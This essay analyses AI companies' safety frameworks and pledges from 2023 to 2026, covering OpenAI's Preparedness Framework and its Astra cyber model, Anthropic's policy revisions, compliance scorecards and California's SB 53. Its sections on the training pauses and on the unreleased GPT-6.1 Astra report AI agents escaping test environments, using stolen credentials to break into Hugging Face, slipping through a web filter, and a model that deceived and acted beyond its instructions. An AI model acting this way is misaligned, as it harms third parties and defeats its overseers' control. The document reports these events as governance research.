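OpenAI has had to apply the cybersecurity rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI may release such a model only with strong safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI must then halt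 further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, for which it sets warning scores in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask experts for deeper tests. The group uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, so the scores alone do not determine its conclusion. It then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision.

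On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level. By 1 September the company had decided that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. While working on these, Astra found and used two more flaws that were still unknown. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page,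 and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the experts had tried one browser and one operating system. OpenAI took the cautious view that this was enough to meet the definition. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks, extended its monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In a test using jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

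OpenAI is supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figures, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5 percent was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described a revision as future work. The AEC's reviewers had usually worked from dose limits that an independent committee had already set, whereas OpenAI was working out what a Critical model needed while it was building one.

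### Who judges, who can see and who can amend

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows the same general pattern, as does Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025. The table uses each company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because all three have one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
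|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | At the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or could automate a research team's work at comparable cost |
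| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| What outsiders see | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions, and outside review in some cases | Results published with major releases, and outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted | Reports on models; the company aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
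| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a designated person, after the group's recommendation | The company, which publishes its revisions |

The numbers are less precise than they look. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of about 81-fold in the same time. Anthropic has to estimate that gain, whereas the AEC's reviewers could read a dose off a form. It also has to estimate how much of any speed-up comes from automation and how much from hiring more people or buying more chips.

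In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this definition referred to the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it changed the definition again, to exclude the case where progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, and such a trend might simply continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold. The July change therefore did not prevent that announcement, though a company has an obvious temptation to redefine a threshold as its models get close to it.

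In all three companies, the people who make the judgments work for the company, much as the Secretary who approved an Army experiment in 1953 ran the department that wanted the results. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Staff may also depend on management for their jobs. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

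At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the "ultimate determination". They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

Anthropic promises outsiders the most. It has to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. An outside reviewer must see the full report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the redactions hide something a safety researcher would need. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release. A different outsider checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. That review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so it resembles the certification that chemical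 companies introduced in 2005.

Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy, with a list of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can change their policies without approval from a government or an outside evaluator, and neither promises advance notice. The published change logs let critics see what a company has removed, which soldiers could not do with the Pentagon's 1953 policy.

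### Anthropic's commitment to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The October 2024 version kept the promise but made the procedures more flexible. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because a fixed test might miss a new danger, and instead required staff to make a case that a model was well short of each threshold. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders can check whether a company ran a named test on time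 much more easily than whether it made a good case.

The two revisions of 2025 were smaller. In March Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced governments develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, because dangerous abilities did not develop in distinct levels. In May it decided that its security standard for the next class of models did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing one. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the more likely danger was large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions.

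In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." According to Anthropic, the old policy had required it to reduce risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

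Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. The situation that worried Anthropic was a close race against a careless rival, and there it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. It also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

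Anthropic's argument about rivals is better than the one Friedrich Müller made against a German regulator in 1930, because a hospital that asks for consent protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do, while one AI company's caution does not protect anyone from another company's model. But every company in a close race can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on that claim, the board and the Trust must both approve its risk report, which must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic can also still pause when no rule requires it. In November 2026 it paused the general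 release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Anthropic also added a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Some are quite specific. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was that by January 2027 the company would be at least as good at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic grades itself on these goals, but a target with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than the chemical industry's open-ended promise to cut waste.

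### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI made its own requirements depend partly on competitors, ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI may lower them if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, because the general danger would then be higher and OpenAI's own precautions would do less to reduce it. It must first "rigorously" confirm what the rival did. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

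The duty to announce the change is valuable because customers and governments could object. The other conditions are weaker than they look, because OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It could also keep its promise to stay ahead of the least careful company with safeguards well below what it had considered necessary the year before. Google DeepMind had added a similar qualification in February 2025, when it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Since February 2026, all three companies' frameworks have allowed them to do less if their rivals do less.

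OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The revision made AI self-improvement a separate category and paid more attention to models that might act against their developers' wishes. It also removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which now covered only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and it thought many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole.

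The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society had to respond to many aspects of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that OpenAI's first framework had set its Critical level at a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model might well cause harm on the scale OpenAI had in mind, so his objection is good, at least for the extreme case.

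Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, according to OpenAI (2026), but OpenAI no longer tracks that risk in its own framework.

Another critic wrote in a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the new version was much better on the dangers of models that OpenAI uses internally. But the critic complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The missing pass marks in the Astra case support this criticism.

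### The joint pledges

The companies have also made promises together, usually at a government's invitation. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to a list of voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to report each model's abilities and limits publicly and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments did not name anyone to check whether the companies kept them.

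At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies chose their own thresholds and had to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in assessing the risks. These commitments did not name an inspector either. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, just as a journal editor could check whether a trial had a registration number, but it was much harder to tell whether the company would follow its framework.

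President Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call. The text, available as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. The signatories also agreed to work on common evaluation methods and on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

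The Paris signatories promised to comply with safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", with independent third-party evaluation. They did not name the authorities or the evaluators, and the developers' own promise to support outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that there are no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States, which had negotiated its own accord with AI companies in September.

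Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. King Charles had invited the participants to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences, drafted the text. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control, and they also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding, and does not mention anyone appointed to check that companies follow them. Endorsing human dignity restricts a company less than accepting an outside evaluator does, which may be why Google signed in December and not in November, though it may also have had other reasons.

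## 2023 to 2026: what AI companies did when their commitments came due

The White House commitments of 2023 are the broadest test of whether AI companies keep their promises, because sixteen companies eventually signed much the same list. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for public evidence that each company had done what it promised by the end of 2024. On average, they found evidence for about 53 percent of the items they checked.

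### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for an indicator only if its own publications contained enough evidence that the company had met it. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, and the whole group settled the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, since a promise to "protect children" could mean very different things to a chatbot company and a social network.

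OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent. The table shows where it gained and lost them.

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) | 3 | 3 | |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 4 | |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | |
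| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Reports on limitations and on appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | Empowered trust and safety teams |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Support for initiatives that help citizens understand AI |

To get the point for trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so.

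Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 76.7 percent and Microsoft 73.3 percent. The median was 50 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3 percent.

The companies scored lowest on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three.

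### What a published document can prove

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to tell the public how they were keeping their commitments, but Wang and colleagues still counted a lack of disclosure as failure. This is a particular problem for security, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Nvidia's score of zero does not show that its models were easy to steal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

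A company could also score well without doing much. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that made no images or audio received full scores. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9 percent, which was still the best result for any commitment.

OpenAI's full marks for rewarding outsiders for reporting problems need qualifying. In July 2024, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reported a complaint by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He said that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, which the White House commitment was supposed to cover. OpenAI may have widened the programme before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence that December. Stein-Perlman also thought the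 commitment was so loosely worded that a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that left out jailbreaks.

OpenAI also got all three points for red-teaming. But Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A company can earn a point for publishing an account of its tests, regardless of how long the testers had.

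Even accurate scores would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because Wang and colleagues' study has no figures from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that refused to sign. The medical archives have the same gap. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which brings in no money. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably already suited the commitments better.

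### The grades of 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. No company got better than a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

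These grades don't show whether companies had improved since Wang and colleagues' scoring. The reviewers judged companies by their own standards of good practice rather than by the companies' promises, and none of the three companies that failed had signed the White House commitments. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several reviewers share the institute's worries and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and leave customers to add safeguards.

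The grades by subject are more informative than the totals because they show that the companies were much better at publishing information than at convincing the reviewers that their published safety measures would work. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, and the best for a safety framework was a B-. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which means having a credible plan to keep control of much more capable systems.

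Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, both signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute reported in its index that Z.ai had no published framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company appears to have faced a penalty for missing the deadline, although compliance was easy to check.

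Neither scorecard can count promises that companies withdraw before they come due, because withdrawing a promise early doesn't break it. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. We can tell whether a promise restrains anyone only by looking at occasions when keeping it meant giving up something they wanted.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

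In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. Its policy required stronger safeguards before the release of a model at that level. Anthropic therefore added classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers and block those involving this kind of help. It also tightened security around the model's weights, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its servers.

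In research that Anthropic had published that January, classifiers of this type raised the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent and led it to refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted drawbacks of this kind during a close race with other companies, for a model that might not have needed the classifiers.

The usual alternative explanations for Anthropic's action are weak. No accident had embarrassed the company into acting. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, California had not yet passed its law, and the US government had rescinded its main executive order on AI. Fear of bad publicity is a more plausible explanation, because Anthropic markets itself as the careful company and critics would have noticed if it had ignored its best-known rule. But even then, the promise was partly responsible, because it gave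 critics something specific to hold the company to.

Keeping the rule also did not require Anthropic to delay the model for months or give up a market, and the classifiers targeted a narrow group of requests that almost no paying customer makes. About a week before the release, Anthropic had also made the rule easier to keep by dropping the requirement that its security should stop sophisticated insiders. The episode is still the best evidence in the AI record that a company's own written rule can change what it does, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept the rule if doing so had required a much larger sacrifice.

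### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI took its most expensive precautions after things had gone wrong. In July 2026, a swarm of its agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

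In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company cited the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used by the work being monitored, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

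A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested for other gaps by attacking its own system. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead.

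The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again", 2026) that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running throughout, so OpenAI lost research time but kept the income from its existing products.

The Preparedness Framework may partly explain the pauses. Under the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even while it is still developing a Critical model such as Astra, so when an agent got through the safeguards, OpenAI was arguably required to pause. A written safety case probably helped too, because staff could see at once which assumption had failed.

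The incidents are the simpler explanation, and Anthropic provides a rough comparison. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had got out of badly configured test environments and reached real systems. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, as 北京商报 also reported. Its framework and thresholds were different, but it responded to the same kind of accident in much the same way, which suggests that the accidents prompted the response, rather than the wording of either framework.

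OpenAI was also under pressure by 11 September. Employees had resigned, former researchers' warnings had gone viral, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had talked to staff about a joint pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training if it can use some of the chips to serve customers, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did this.

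OpenAI changed its conduct first and then began turning the change into a written procedure, the reverse of how a code is supposed to work. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation and calling full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November it said it was now monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

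The public mostly had to rely on each company to report what its own models had done. Two organisations did not notice that Claude models had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them. The companies deserve credit for disclosing these accidents, but outsiders cannot tell how many others there were.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On the same day, 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision hours earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

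OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that it had paid to train and had expected to be a major improvement at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. This required a sacrifice that publishing a document does not. It was a change in conduct, and possibly the most striking in the AI record.

It is harder to say which promise OpenAI was keeping. In Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Jain cites an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment but does not mention a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. If the bar was an internal standard, outsiders could not have known beforehand where it was or complained if OpenAI had lowered it.

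OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Beaumont notes that it made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to answer for misuse of its models. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, so releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been reckless commercially as well as morally. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or opens their apps uninvited. Safety and commercial interest both favored holding back a model with this fault, but they might conflict over a model that was obedient, popular and useful for making weapons.

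The sacrifice was also smaller than it first looked, because OpenAI had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models later that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This doesn't make the decision insincere, but it does mean that the promise was not tested on its own.

### Late and missing system cards

Publishing a system card (or model card), a report on a model's tests and risks, is easier than cancelling a launch, but several companies have released models without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, sparse model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

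Whether these were broken promises depends on definitions. Wang and colleagues explain that the White House commitments covered models more powerful than the best one a company already had. OpenAI had stronger reasoning models than GPT-4.1, so it had a fair argument that the commitment did not apply. Google argued that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, which is less convincing because it was presenting the model as its most intelligent and the public could already use it. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its framework.

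No accident or government order caused these delays, and the promise should have been easy to keep because it cost little. The most likely reason is that a company can earn money from a finished model from the day it comes out and publish the report later. Critics noticed the missing cards almost immediately, and Google and xAI eventually published theirs. The sponsors of clinical trials behaved similarly when they posted results after the legal deadline but before anyone had fined them. Outsiders can often get a document eventually if they can see that it is missing. But a system card published six weeks late doesn't help someone deciding whether to rely on the model in its first month.

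### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It made an unusually concrete pledge to give the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. That month *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

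OpenAI could say that the four years do not end until July 2027, and that other teams' safety research should count. Its total computing power has grown so much that a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 must now be a small part of the total. But it has not published how much computing power it has used for safety research, so nobody outside the company can check whether it is keeping the pledge, even though the pledge included a specific number.

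The obvious explanation is that safety researchers and product teams were competing for the same chips. The fifth that OpenAI promised in 2023 was for research on a danger that most people still thought was far away. By contrast, in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it was willing to spend about a fifth extra on monitoring the models it considered most dangerous, though the two figures measure different things.

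### The three dismissals

By 2 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described an internal investigation into how they handled sensitive information, some of which they allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. On 9 October OpenAI said it had found a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had disclosed. According to ABC News, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging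 Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality policy while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company that has just had a break-in has real secrets to protect, including weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed. Without seeing the policy and the messages, an outsider can't say whether the penalty was fair. OpenAI's statement is too vague to test, and the researchers aren't neutral about their own dismissal.

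It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke a commitment. The researchers urged it to keep two promises, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Six weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations were starting such work. The announcement counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to shut METR out. OpenAI may also have been responding to the bad publicity or carrying out a plan already under way.

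Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals matter because employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company is following its own rules. The researchers feared that how OpenAI talked about their case had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had left the Public Health Service before he went to the press. An AI researcher who might lose a very well-paid job for sending an evaluator the wrong document has a strong reason not to share any documents at all.

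Good policies don't necessarily protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

### Which of the four levels changed

Companies know the rules because they wrote or signed them, and most of the leading American ones have adopted a framework. Many doctors in 1950, by contrast, had never seen the AMA's principles. Adoption has also spread beyond the frontier companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but that this work is not keeping up with how fast they deploy AI.

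Companies have also changed their procedures, and some of the changes go beyond written policy. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape, and a review team got the alert three minutes later, according to 北京商报. But OpenAI built much of this monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, three years after it had signed the White House commitments.

AI companies have changed their conduct in a handful of known cases. As far as outsiders can tell, only Anthropic's 2025 safeguards followed mainly from a written rule. The training pauses followed accidents, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed bad test results at a time of intense scrutiny. The frameworks still deserve some credit for these changes, because a company that had never tested for deception would not have known it had a problem. The promises seem to have led companies to look for danger much more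 reliably than to spend money on addressing it before something went wrong.

It is becoming harder to tell whether promises or other causes explain what companies do, because California or European Union law now also requires some of what OpenAI promises. A company that publishes a report on time may be doing so because it promised to or because the law requires it.

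## 2025 to 2026: outside checks on AI companies' safety frameworks

On 29 September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first American law that requires AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Until then, no law required a company in the United States to have a safety framework, though a company that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers.

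### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

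The state also receives information that isn't public. Companies must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue over a missing report, a materially false statement about risk or a failure to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which the strictest duties apply. SB 53 gives no official the power to approve a model or block its release.

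The company still writes its own framework and can change it, but it must publish any material change and explain why within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented that. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, because the attorney general can prove a breach much more easily when the promise is precise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

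The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under the 2025 text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

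SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, even if OpenAI had fired them only for talking to METR.

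An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but its sponsor removed that requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

### The first complaints and lawsuits

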